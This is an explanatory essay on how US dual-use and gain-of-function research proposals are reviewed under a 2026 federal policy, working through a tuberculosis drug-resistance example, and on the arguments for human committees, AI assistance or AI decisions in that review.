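# AI review of dual-use research proposals compared with biosafety committees

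## How dual-use research proposals are reviewed

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but its results or products could also do serious harm if they are misused or escape. It occurs in many fields, and the life sciences have the most developed system for reviewing it. A study of how a virus spreads between animals can help vaccine makers, but it can also leave a laboratory holding a more contagious virus. In the United States, researchers, university committees and federal officials examine such proposals before the government funds the work. AI systems can now read the same proposals and return a classification, a risk assessment or a decision. Whether they should assist these reviewers, replace them or be kept out of the process depends partly on what the reviewers have to decide, and the American rules on that changed in July 2026.

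The dangers include accidents and misuse. Biosafety deals with accidents. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines it as the practices, controls and containment that reduce the risk of unintentional exposure to a pathogen or of its release. Biosecurity deals with misuse. It means protecting dangerous agents, and critical information about them, from theft, diversion and intentional release. A technician catching the strain under study is a biosafety failure. The theft of a vial is a biosecurity failure, and publishing a result that helps an attacker raises the same concern even if no material leaves the lab. These risks need different precautions because good air filtration, for example, protects neighbours from an accidental release but doesn't stop someone from misusing published results.

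Much of the public argument concerns gain-of-function research, a phrase with a wide and a narrow sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* uses the wide sense, which covers any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. This includes uncontroversial work such as engineering bacteria to make human insulin. News reports tend to use a narrower sense. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, uses the phrase for altering infectious agents or toxins so that they cause more disease, spread more easily or infect new hosts. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for part of the field, which it calls "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research.

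### From recombinant DNA to the 2026 policy

The oldest American rules concern accidents. In 1975, biologists met in Asilomar, California, to debate the hazards of recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for such work. The guidelines have been amended many times and are still a condition of NIH funding. Under them, an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) at the university or company checks whether the planned containment suits the experiment. Its members include scientists and people from the surrounding community. Under the rules on NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and some laboratory exposures immediately. They must also post the minutes of every IBC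 meeting held since June 1, 2025 on a public website.

Rules aimed at misuse came decades later. A 2012 policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) required federal agencies to screen the projects they funded. A 2014 policy extended similar duties to universities, which had to set up an institutional review entity (IRE) to assess dual-use risks and benefits. Both policies covered a project only if it used one of 15 named agents and toxins and could also produce one of seven kinds of effect. In 2017 the health department added a framework, known as P3CO, for research that could create enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens. It reviewed only a handful of projects under that framework.

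In 2024 the government merged its policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC) and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, describe DURC as Category 1 of the merged policy and the pathogen research as Category 2. NIH planned to apply the policy from May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that paused dangerous research on pathogens and toxins and gave the White House science office and the National Security Advisor 120 days to develop a new policy with the funding agencies, according to the University of Minnesota's summary, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June NIH ended support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, as the University of Maine explained to its researchers.

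The new policy was due in early September 2025. It is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. It replaces the 2024 policy and the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director presents it as the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The bigger change for reviewers may be that the policy starts from the potential consequences of the research, whereas the old frameworks started from a limited list of pathogens, a change Cobb (2026) describes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A reviewer can quickly check a proposal against a list of 15 names, but the 2026 policy requires them to predict what an experiment might produce and what might follow from that.

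### A tuberculosis proposal under the 2026 policy

Suppose a microbiologist at an American university wants NIH to fund a study of how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a new drug. The aim is to develop a test that would warn doctors early when the drug is going to fail in a patient. The study could also produce bacteria that resist the drug. Such a proposal is plausible, since about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

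The applicant is the first reviewer. Before submitting a proposal, the principal investigator, meaning the senior scientist on the project, must decide whether the research meets the definition of DGOF research or of "potential DGOF" research, and must attest to the answer in writing. Both definitions refer to seven outcomes:

1. making the harmful consequences of a biological agent worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
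2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of immunization against it;
3. giving the agent resistance to useful preventive measures or treatments, in medicine or in agriculture, or helping it evade detection;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ability to disseminate it;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
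7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research with a listed outcome qualifies only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines this as an event with substantially negative effects on at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Information alone can also cause the harm.

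The tuberculosis study clearly involves the third outcome. If the investigator concludes that it may meet either definition, the university's IRE reviews the proposal before it is submitted. Under the 2026 policy, an IRE must have at least five members with enough life-science expertise to review potential DGOF research, and none may have a conflict of interest with the work. The policy encourages but does not require universities to add members of the local community and of the IBC. Practice under the older rules suggests that some universities will exclude community members. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which the Texas university approved in January, makes the IRE a subset of the IBC and leaves out the community members that an IBC must have.

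The IRE and the investigator together write an initial risk-benefit analysis, including the possible consequences for society, and send their findings to NIH. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate, and the university attests that someone has evaluated it for DGOF concerns. Compliance with the policy is to become "material" to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act, which the government uses to recover money from people who deceive it. A recipient that deliberately and falsely attests that its research raises no DGOF concerns can lose its federal research funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

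Like any funding agency, NIH must then review the attestations on every life-science proposal it is considering and identify any DGOF or potential DGOF research that the applicant and the university missed. If NIH agrees that the tuberculosis study is potential DGOF research and still wants to fund it, it notifies the university and the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), a single federal panel that serves all the agencies. The IRE and the investigator then write the main documents the panel will read, a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must set out changes to the experiments that ensure no DGOF research takes place, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity, restricted access to laboratories and materials, and advance notice to journals.

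The ITPRB includes officials and outside experts from fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, biosecurity, law enforcement, ethics and public health. It must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defense agencies can contribute information. The panel should send its recommendation to the funding agency within 90 calendar days of receiving the materials "to the extent practicable", so the 90 days are a target. NIH makes the final funding decision. A faster review, with a 30-day target, is available for research that responds directly to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security.

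If the proposal is funded, the university's IRE checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan and that the plan still fits the risk. If the work or its context changes in a way that raises the risk, the investigator must stop and notify the IRE, the designated official and NIH. If the work may have crossed into DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify all three within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report unexpected DGOF research can bring the same penalties as other violations.

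Review is much shorter if the investigator attests that the study is neither DGOF nor potential DGOF research. No initial risk-benefit analysis is required, and the ITPRB will not see the full proposal unless NIH disagrees or the panel picks the attestation for audit. The duty to monitor the research still applies. Most proposals will follow this shorter process, and their main safeguards are the investigator's own reading of the definitions and the university's and agency's checks of that reading.

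### Classifying a proposal and weighing it

The steps above require two kinds of judgment. The reviewer must use the definitions to classify a proposal as DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and must weigh the study's possible benefits against its risks to decide whether it is worth doing. These tasks require different skills, so a human or AI reviewer could do one well and the other badly. The policy leaves much unspecified in both tasks.

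Classification depends heavily on phrases about likelihood, none of them quantified. Research is DGOF, which the government will never fund, if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome. It is potential DGOF, which the government may fund after review, if it "could potentially result in" one. The line between the two therefore lies somewhere between a substantial risk and a possibility. The phrase "has the potential", defined at the end of the policy, applies when relevant experts would generally expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome they consider technically possible and highly unlikely does not count.

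That is a helpful minimum, but the phrase it explains appears in neither of the two definitions. The phrase is used elsewhere, for instance in the passages about which universities need an IRE and when an investigator must halt a project. It is sensible to apply the standard to potential DGOF research too, because without some minimum, "could potentially" would cover much of microbiology. But the standard depends on what experts would generally expect, so it doesn't resolve cases where they disagree. For example, one virologist might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of a listed outcome negligible, while another might consider it the kind of risk the panel was set up to review.

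If the laboratory in the tuberculosis case intends to obtain resistant bacteria, the study "seeks" the third outcome, and the likelihood of that outcome no longer matters. The proposal is then DGOF research, and ineligible for funding, if it also meets the test of significant negative societal consequences. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it does. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. 虎嗅网 reports that, for this reason, scientists who spoke about the 2025 pause thought the rules were catching work of no great danger. But resistance makes tuberculosis hard to treat, the policy requires only that serious consequences "could" follow, and harm to public health alone is enough. Reviewers will probably let the study through if they think about a single infected technician, but may not if they imagine the strain circulating for years in a crowded city.

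A footnote to the definition of DGOF research makes the boundary even harder to find. According to the footnote, some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, and readers should weigh this potential benefit against the negative consequences for society. Because this weighing is part of the definition, two reviewers could agree on every fact about the tuberculosis study, including how likely resistance is and how far a resistant strain might spread, and still classify it differently if one of them values the diagnostic test more highly. The footnote also fits poorly with the policy's opening, which describes research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks and which nobody should undertake "in any circumstance", because the ban is not quite absolute if reviewers must weigh benefits to decide what it covers.

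The policy specifies who must weigh a proposal's risks against its benefits and when, but gives little guidance on how. It has no common scale for the two. It does not settle how a small chance of an epidemic compares with a probable but modest gain in treatment, whether benefits to patients abroad count equally, or how sure anyone must be of the risks or the benefits. The ITPRB is to write its own charter, procedures and criteria, and funding agencies are to define review standards in their guidance, so some of these gaps may close. Agency heads may request the fast route for emergencies only if the potential benefits exceed the potential risks, so someone has to weigh them before the panel that exists to advise on that judgment.

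The panel's task is also ambiguous. The policy's summary table gives the purpose of ITPRB review as ensuring that the research does not meet the definition of DGOF, which is a matter of classification. But under the section on the panel, its recommendation is based on the full risk-benefit assessment, which looks like weighing risks against benefits. The policy's definitions also describe the risk mitigation plan as *not* a plan for allowing DGOF or potential DGOF research, although the panel may recommend potential DGOF research for funding. The intention is probably that changes to the experiments should take a project out of the dangerous category before work begins. For the tuberculosis laboratory, that might mean redesigning the study so that resistance is no longer a goal, if the scientific question survives the redesign.

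Scientists immediately noticed the policy's loose wording. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared the policy would complicate the rules instead of clarifying them. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist and long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, told reporters that it could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, saw it as an attempt to discourage all infectious disease research. In a statement that CIDRAP quotes, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines its research categories broadly and that shutting down the work they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

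There is a good argument for the broad wording, though, because a list covers only the organisms its writers thought of. Mirror organisms, which no one has yet made, would be unlikely to appear on a list of known pathogens, but a rule about consequences easily covers them. A list also gives researchers an incentive to work just outside it. The drawback of the broad wording is that reviewers must now use judgment where they once looked up a name, and different universities may judge differently. The drafters seem to have expected this, since the policy allows the White House and other agencies to review samples of studies to see whether funders are applying it consistently.

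The policy does not specify who or what may help a reviewer. Its only mention of artificial intelligence is that an interagency group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The ban exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern, but it covers proposals to make such agents in the laboratory. The policy neither prohibits a university from using an AI system to screen its proposals nor gives it credit for doing so. With AI screening, the investigator would still have to sign the attestation, and the IRE would still need its five expert members.

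### What is in force in December 2026

The policy has formally replaced its predecessors, but the process it describes does not yet seem to be running. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the notice that accompanied the release, keeps the pause on potential DGOF projects until NIH has its own requirements in place. Once the agencies have issued guidance and the ITPRB exists, the suspension ends and the paused projects can enter review. The policy sets these deadlines, counted here from July 20:

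| Task | Deadline | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies establish the ITPRB | October 18, 2026 | No public list of members known |
| Agencies issue guidance to research institutions | November 17, 2026 | No NIH guidance known |
| Federal officials publish lists of foreign entities of concern | November 17, 2026 | Not established |
| Universities set up an IRE and name a responsible official | January 16, 2027 | Not yet due |
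| Agencies add the new terms to grants and contracts | January 16, 2027 | Not yet due |

The first two deadlines have passed, even counting from the release on July 28, as Cobb does. The panel may have members, or guidance may exist, without the public having noticed. The policy also gives two different dates for guidance. One passage gives funding agencies 120 days to issue it to institutions, and another gives department and agency heads 180 days, which would run to mid-January 2027. An agency that has published nothing by December may therefore consider itself on time. If NIH classed the tuberculosis proposal as potential DGOF research today, the proposal would most likely wait.

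Biosafety review is changing separately. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines with a policy covering biohazards in general. The comment period closed on October 19, and no final version appears to have come out since. Even if one has, the old guidelines are still in force, because the new policy would take effect six months after its final publication, in spring 2027 at the earliest.

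The draft policy would have IBCs review more high-risk research and less low-risk research. The present guidelines apply to recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a tuberculosis study that used only naturally occurring bacteria could fall outside them, although many universities send such work to their IBC anyway. According to NIH's comparison table (2026), the new policy would cover naturally occurring agents that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, and would drop genetically modified plants. It would also permit delegated review, which the current rules forbid, so that one or a few IBC members could approve certain lower-risk experiments on behalf of the whole committee. Work with the tuberculosis bacterium would not qualify, because NIH places the bacterium in Risk Group 3, the second highest of four, and delegated review for naturally occurring agents stops at Risk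 Group 2.

Several of the proposed changes would make local biosafety review more open. Universities would have to use standard templates for minutes and incident reports, keep a current list of IBC members on their websites and post every incident report publicly, including those too minor to send to NIH. Outsiders can currently obtain the reports through freedom of information requests. If the draft is adopted in this form, the public record of local biosafety review will become much easier to compare across institutions. No similar changes are expected for dual-use review, where the ITPRB will publish an annual report on its recommendations with the sensitive parts left out.

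All these rules depend on federal money. A university that takes federal life-science funding must also look for potential DGOF and DGOF research among its privately funded projects and report its findings each year, but the policy does not forbid that research. A company with no federal grants is only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, a complete ban would need legislation. Bills introduced in both houses of Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

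Other countries take different approaches. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since 2015, requires laboratories to hold a federal licence to work with most disease-causing agents, whoever pays for the research. Research institutions applying for a licence must explain how they will manage biosafety and biosecurity risks. In Canada, the tuberculosis study would therefore come under federal oversight even with a private sponsor. Germany relies more on scientists to regulate themselves. Its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy, the Leopoldina, run a joint committee that supports a network of local ethics committees for security-relevant research, which mostly give advice. In 2014 the German Ethics Council recommended a law requiring researchers to consult a national commission before starting dual-use research of concern, but Germany passed no such law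 over the next decade.

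## The cases for human committees, AI assistance and AI decisions

People now make all the decisions about a proposal like the tuberculosis study. They could continue to do so under better rules, use an AI system to help, or hand some or all of the decisions over to one. These three positions come from separate literatures whose authors rarely respond to one another. Most people who want to reform dual-use review argue about which humans should decide and hardly mention AI. The most detailed proposal for AI assistance comes from ethicists concerned with research on human volunteers, and the evidence for AI decisions comes mainly from psychology.

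### Human committees, reformed

The case for keeping humans in charge starts from the claim that facts alone can't settle whether a dangerous study is worth doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone agrees the tuberculosis study has one chance in 10,000 of starting an outbreak that would kill 10,000 people, and that the diagnostic test would save two lives a year. The expected loss is one life, so a reviewer who counts only expected lives approves the study. Another reviewer might refuse because the people who would die in the outbreak never agreed to the risk, or because an epidemic does damage that a count of deaths leaves out. Neither reviewer is wrong about the biology. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) favour using AI in ethics review but regard weighing competing moral considerations as a human task. They also acknowledge that people may see even partial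 delegation to a machine as an abdication of responsibility.

Congress could decide how much risk a given benefit justifies, and an AI could apply that standard without a human weighing every case. But nobody has written such a standard, and legislators don't seem to want one. The main reform bill in Congress lists 11 considerations for reviewers, including threats to public health, likely benefits and whether a safer method would give the same benefits, but makes no single one decisive. If it passed, human and AI reviewers would both have to choose how to weigh these considerations, but Congress could summon a human reviewer to explain those choices.

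The next premise is that someone must answer for the decision. The 2026 policy already penalises false attestations. The reform bill goes further, requiring applicants to attest under penalty of perjury. Agency employees who knowingly failed to check those attestations would permanently lose any relevant security clearance. Such threats work on people because they have careers and reputations to lose. If an AI system approved a disastrous study, responsibility would have to fall on its developer or the official who chose to use it, and each could blame the other.

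Committees may be less accountable in practice than this suggests. In an interview in the research ethics newsletter SPIRIT (also titled *Chat-IRB?*), Joel Seah, a co-author of the Chat-IRB paper, asks how often anyone has traced harm to a research participant back to an ethics board's decision. If this has almost never happened, the threat of blame is probably not what keeps reviewers careful.

Defenders of local committees add that their members know things that proposals leave out. They may know that a laboratory has just lost its most experienced technician, or that its leader takes safety training seriously. Porsdam Mann and colleagues give a similar reason for placing ethics boards inside institutions, where members can understand the local research and the people it affects. But reviewers who know a laboratory well are often the applicant's colleagues, and they work for the university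 that would receive the grant.

The best-known reform would move the final decision as far as possible from anyone with a stake in the research. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), sponsored by Senators Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, would create an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The President would appoint its nine members: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. None could have been a federal employee in the previous three years. No more than four at a time could have present or past ties to certain agencies, including the Department of Defense and NIH's infectious disease institute. Members would have to disclose any role they had played in high-risk research, and the President could remove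 them only for causes such as neglect of duty.

The board would have much more power than the ITPRB, which only advises. It would decide by binding majority vote, within 120 days, whether an agency could fund a high-risk project. It would set minimum requirements for containment, security and staff vetting. It would also make the final decision on what counts as high-risk research, and could call in any life-science proposal for review, including one whose applicant had declared it safe. Each year it would publish a report on its decisions, with a classified annex, in which members could record their own views of any problems.

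The bill relies partly on a list of organisms, as the old American rules did. It covers gain-of-function and dual-use research on "high-consequence" pathogens, and names 15 viruses, groups of viruses and bacteria in that category. The tuberculosis bacterium isn't among them, and would qualify only if the board added it or if reviewers thought it likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. The study that might well count as potential DGOF research under the 2026 policy could therefore not require review by the stricter body.

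Supporters of the bill mostly argue that NIH cannot be trusted. Senator Rand Paul promises decisions free from financial motives in a release from his office, *Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan Risky Research Review Act Approved* (2025). Representative Morgan Griffith, who introduced the House version, argues that NIH proved incapable of reviewing risky applications in the case of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed NIH money to a laboratory in Wuhan. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* backs the bill and calls for moving final approval from NIH to an independent commission of scientists and security experts.

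A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on July 30, 2025. Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills* identifies the two opponents as Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim. The bill went to the full Senate that September but does not appear to have received a floor vote. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025), lists none. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

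Other reformers think a new board would be too small a change. Sam Weiss Evans argues in *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, that the government waits for something to go wrong, then picks the most readily available fix and assigns it to whichever agency is convenient, so dozens of agencies now share responsibility with little coordination. Evans wants a single agency for biosafety and biosecurity. A congressional commission on biotechnology unanimously recommended a consolidated body in 2025, and a bill introduced in 2026 would require the White House to plan for better-organised oversight, which might include a new agency. Evans also describes a "streetlight effect", in which each part of the system notices only the dangers that its existing tools can handle. AI reviewers have this problem too, because a system trained on past decisions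 will tend to look for the same dangers as past reviewers.

The independent board would strengthen the case for human review by making clear who is answerable and by using reviewers with fewer ties to the applicant. It would weaken the case in one respect, because its nine members in Washington would know little about a particular laboratory. Combining the board with the local IREs that the 2026 policy already requires would recover some of that knowledge.

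### AI assistance

The proposed board would have at most 25 staff, yet agencies would have to notify it 30 days before funding any life-science research. NIH alone makes thousands of new awards a year. A staff of that size couldn't read them all closely, but an AI system could at least sort them. Supporters of AI assistance want people to keep making the decisions while a machine does much of the reading.

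Porsdam Mann and colleagues developed the idea for institutional review boards, which protect research participants and are separate from the IBCs and IREs that deal with biological hazards. They describe these boards as slow, understaffed and inconsistent in how they treat very similar studies, often with no searchable record of their past decisions. General-purpose language models offer some help. In an earlier study they cite, researchers gave seven case studies to four such models. Each model found several of the ethical problems, but there were important omissions.

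Their remedy is a model built for one board. The board would choose an existing language model, possibly one it could run on its own servers to protect confidential documents. It would train the model further on the general rules and literature of research ethics, and then on the institution's own policies and past decisions. The model would also be able to look up relevant documents while writing an answer. Before relying on it, staff would compare its output with earlier human decisions on similar cases. Once it was in use, they would study the cases in which the board disagreed with it and use the corrections for more training. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest four uses:

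- **Pre-screening.** The model checks that a submission is complete, flags possible ethical or legal problems and suggests how thorough the review should be. Researchers could also run their own drafts through it before submitting them.
- **Preliminary analysis.** It writes a report for the board that summarises the study, identifies relevant guidelines and past cases, and offers a tentative assessment of risks and benefits.
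- **Consistency checks.** It compares the board's proposed decision with past decisions and with policy. Where they differ, the board can reconsider or explain why this case is special.
- **Decision support.** During the discussion, members ask it questions and receive answers with references.

The board would still make the final decisions. The proposal was only a design when it was published, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues called for pilot studies to test whether it works.

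Pre-screening is the use of AI that carries over best to dual-use review, and it may be more useful there than in the field it came from. If the investigator attests that a study raises no DGOF concerns, the university's IRE may never examine it. An AI system could read every such proposal and send the doubtful ones to the committee. If it could only add proposals to the committee's workload and never remove them, its misses would leave review no worse than it is today, provided that people didn't become less careful because they had the system as a backup. Its false alarms would still take up the committee's time.

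Letting researchers test their drafts with an AI reviewer should produce clearer consent forms and fewer missing documents in ethics review. In dual-use review, however, an applicant who wanted to avoid scrutiny could keep rewording a proposal until the AI stopped flagging it, without changing the experiment. A university could reduce this problem by showing the result only to the committee, but honest applicants would then lose a useful early warning.

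Consistency checks face a more basic obstacle because they need past decisions to compare against. P3CO left very few, the ITPRB has no public record yet, and decisions under the older DURC policies applied a different test. IBC minutes are more plentiful, but they mostly concern containment. Without precedents, Chat-IRB loses much of what distinguishes it from an ordinary chatbot. Universities could start building a record now by writing a short summary of each dual-use decision and the reasons for it. Seah prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent", on the grounds that boards should be free to depart from earlier decisions they now think are wrong.

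A preliminary analysis is also harder to write for dual-use research. The risks of a drug trial fall on volunteers and can often be roughly estimated from earlier trials, whereas those of the tuberculosis study fall mainly on strangers and may depend on what a malicious reader would do with the results. Porsdam Mann and colleagues doubt that their tool would make different boards agree about social and behavioural research, where risk is often subjective, and dual-use risk in biology presents the same difficulty. A document explaining how a study could be misused is also sensitive. Keeping the model on a university's own servers would limit who sees such documents, but a thief could then find them all in one place.

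Using AI to assist committees would require fewer changes than letting it make decisions. A physician or community member on an IRE could ask an AI system for background on drug resistance before voting, and might then rely less on the committee's microbiologists. The ITPRB would need a system cleared for secret material if it wanted to include information from intelligence agencies.

Critics of AI in ethics review worry most about its effect on the people using it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede that board members may think less carefully if they believe a machine has done the hard part, and that their skills could fade over time. This would be a form of automation bias, and the proposed remedies, such as training and reminders that the model can be wrong, are modest. Zhao (2025) reports in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* that critics also fear commercial ethics boards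 would use AI to work faster but less thoroughly. A university eager for grant income could have a similar motive in dual-use review.

### NIH's rule on AI in peer review

NIH forbids even this limited help in reviewing its grant applications. Under NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), peer reviewers may not use language models or other generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The stated reason is confidentiality, since nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends data or who will later see it. Reviewers must sign an agreement not to upload any part of an application to an online AI tool, and NIH extended the policy to members of its advisory councils. It may make exceptions for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the ban that July, and the agency doesn't seem to have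 lifted it since. Searches for newer rules may need to include "Super Intelligence", because NIH adopted that term in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), following an executive order.

NIH's ban on generative AI in peer review probably doesn't cover dual-use review. Peer reviewers assess scientific merit for NIH, whereas an IRE works for the applicant's university and sees the proposal before NIH does. The notice doesn't mention IREs or IBCs, and the ITPRB didn't exist when NIH wrote it. But the reason for the ban, confidentiality, applies to all three, because a proposal for potential DGOF research is more sensitive than most grant applications. A university could keep proposals confidential by running a model on its own secure computers. Peer reviewers seem to be barred from doing even this, because the ban covers all generative AI,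 although its rationale mainly concerns online services.

Pressure on the rule is growing as applications increase. More than 35,000 applications were already under review for a single funding round in September 2026, compared with a previous record of 33,640, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). To cope, most review groups will discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of the usual half or so. Applications ranked in the middle third will not be discussed but can still receive funding, and three assigned reviewers still write critiques of each one. Some of the case for human judgment rests on a committee weighing every proposal together, but much of NIH's peer review no longer works that way.

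NIH staff already use software to screen grants, though not for dual-use risk. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'* describes a "computational text analysis tool" that scans for terms associated with "misalignment with the administration's priorities". Projects that staff identify as misaligned get no new money until the problem is resolved. Employees told Government Executive (*'Highly problematic for a thousand reasons'*, 2026) that they hadn't received the list of terms. The tool appears to look for words, and nothing suggests that it is a language model. Still, it shows that automated review isn't necessarily neutral, because whoever writes the list can apply a political preference to thousands of grants at once, and the staff running the software can't see which terms it scans for.

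### AI decisions

Letting an AI system make the decision has no well-known advocate in biosafety, so the case for it has to draw on evidence from related fields. Seah comes closest to making that case in the SPIRIT interview, suggesting that an ethics board with little expertise in ethics might be right to defer, to some degree, to a system that had proved accurate and reliable. The same reasoning applies to a small university that struggles to find five qualified people for its IRE. But Seah raises deference as a difficult question and doesn't propose abolishing the board.

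The best evidence for going further comes from 70 years of research comparing experts with simple statistical rules. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1954) gathered about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades, whether parolees would reoffend and how psychiatric patients would respond to treatment. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. This surprised many people, because the formulas typically only added up a few scores, while the clinicians could consider anything they liked.

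*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000) confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, combining 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%, and the rest were close. Experience did not remove the experts' disadvantage. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which casts some doubt on the claim that knowing an applicant personally improves a reviewer's judgment. However, in most of the few studies that favoured the experts, they had information that the rule lacked.

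One reason for these results is that people are inconsistent. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied psychologists who diagnosed patients from test scores, and built a simple formula to imitate each one's judgments. Although each formula was based only on the psychologist's own judgments, it was usually a little more accurate than the psychologist, because it applied the same rule every time, while people get tired and distracted.

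Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, call this unwanted variation noise, and argue that organisations badly underestimate it. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases independently, the typical difference between two of them was 55% of their average price. Executives had expected about 10%. The book separates error into two parts, using a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

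Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of judgments around their average. Researchers can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several people. This is useful in dual-use review, where right answers are hard to establish.

Put together, the argument for AI decisions runs as follows:

1. When experts and a fixed rule have the same information, the rule usually predicts at least as well.
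2. Much of the experts' disadvantage comes from noise, which a fixed rule removes.
3. An AI reviewer can apply one standard to every proposal, and it can read long documents that no formula could handle.
4. Dual-use review is similar enough to the tasks in these studies for the results to carry over.

The White House unintentionally supported this argument when it announced the May 2025 order. It complained that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). If subjective interpretation is the problem, having a single reader review every proposal in the country sounds like a solution.

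The claims about experts and rules are well supported in the fields where researchers tested them. The claim about AI reviewers is more doubtful. A formula gives the same answer to the same inputs and ignores everything else, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same proposal. An operator can largely prevent this by fixing the model's version and settings, but a scientifically irrelevant change of wording may still change the result. The advantage of a language model is that it can use information a formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, when he has just broken his leg. A model that reads the whole file can take the broken leg into account. How well current systems judge real proposals has to be measured.

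The comparison with dual-use review is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers could test the formulas in Meehl's and Grove's reviews by following up parolees and patients, but there are hardly any outcomes against which to test decisions about dangerous research. Accidents that start epidemics are very rare, their origins are hard to establish, and misuse might come years after publication. Rejected proposals produce no outcome, so nobody learns whether the rejection was a mistake. Even if 300 approved projects had all ended without an outbreak, the chance of an outbreak could still be as high as about 1% per project, which no sensible reviewer would accept. That figure is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, roughly three divided by the number of projects.

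Without data on outcomes, a reviewer's consistency also doesn't show whether its scores are accurate. Suppose reviewers score danger from 0 to 100, and human committees' scores are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 points. Their mean squared error is 400. An AI reviewer whose scores are always 10 points too low has an error of 100, while one whose scores are always 30 points too low has an error of 900. Both are perfectly consistent, so a test of consistency can't distinguish them. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although missing a dangerous study usually does far more harm than delaying a safe one.

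Laboratory results and expert consensus can partly substitute for outcomes. A laboratory can report whether its bacteria became resistant, so reviewers' predictions about resistance can be checked even if no epidemic follows. Since the 2026 policy partly ties likelihood to expert expectations, an AI system could also learn to predict the consensus of a large expert panel. It might then apply that consensus more consistently than any one committee, much as Goldberg's formulas did, though it would miss whatever the panel missed. Both substitutes help classify a proposal, but they don't help decide whether the diagnostic test is worth the risk. The studies of statistical prediction don't help with that decision either, because they compared forecasts of facts.

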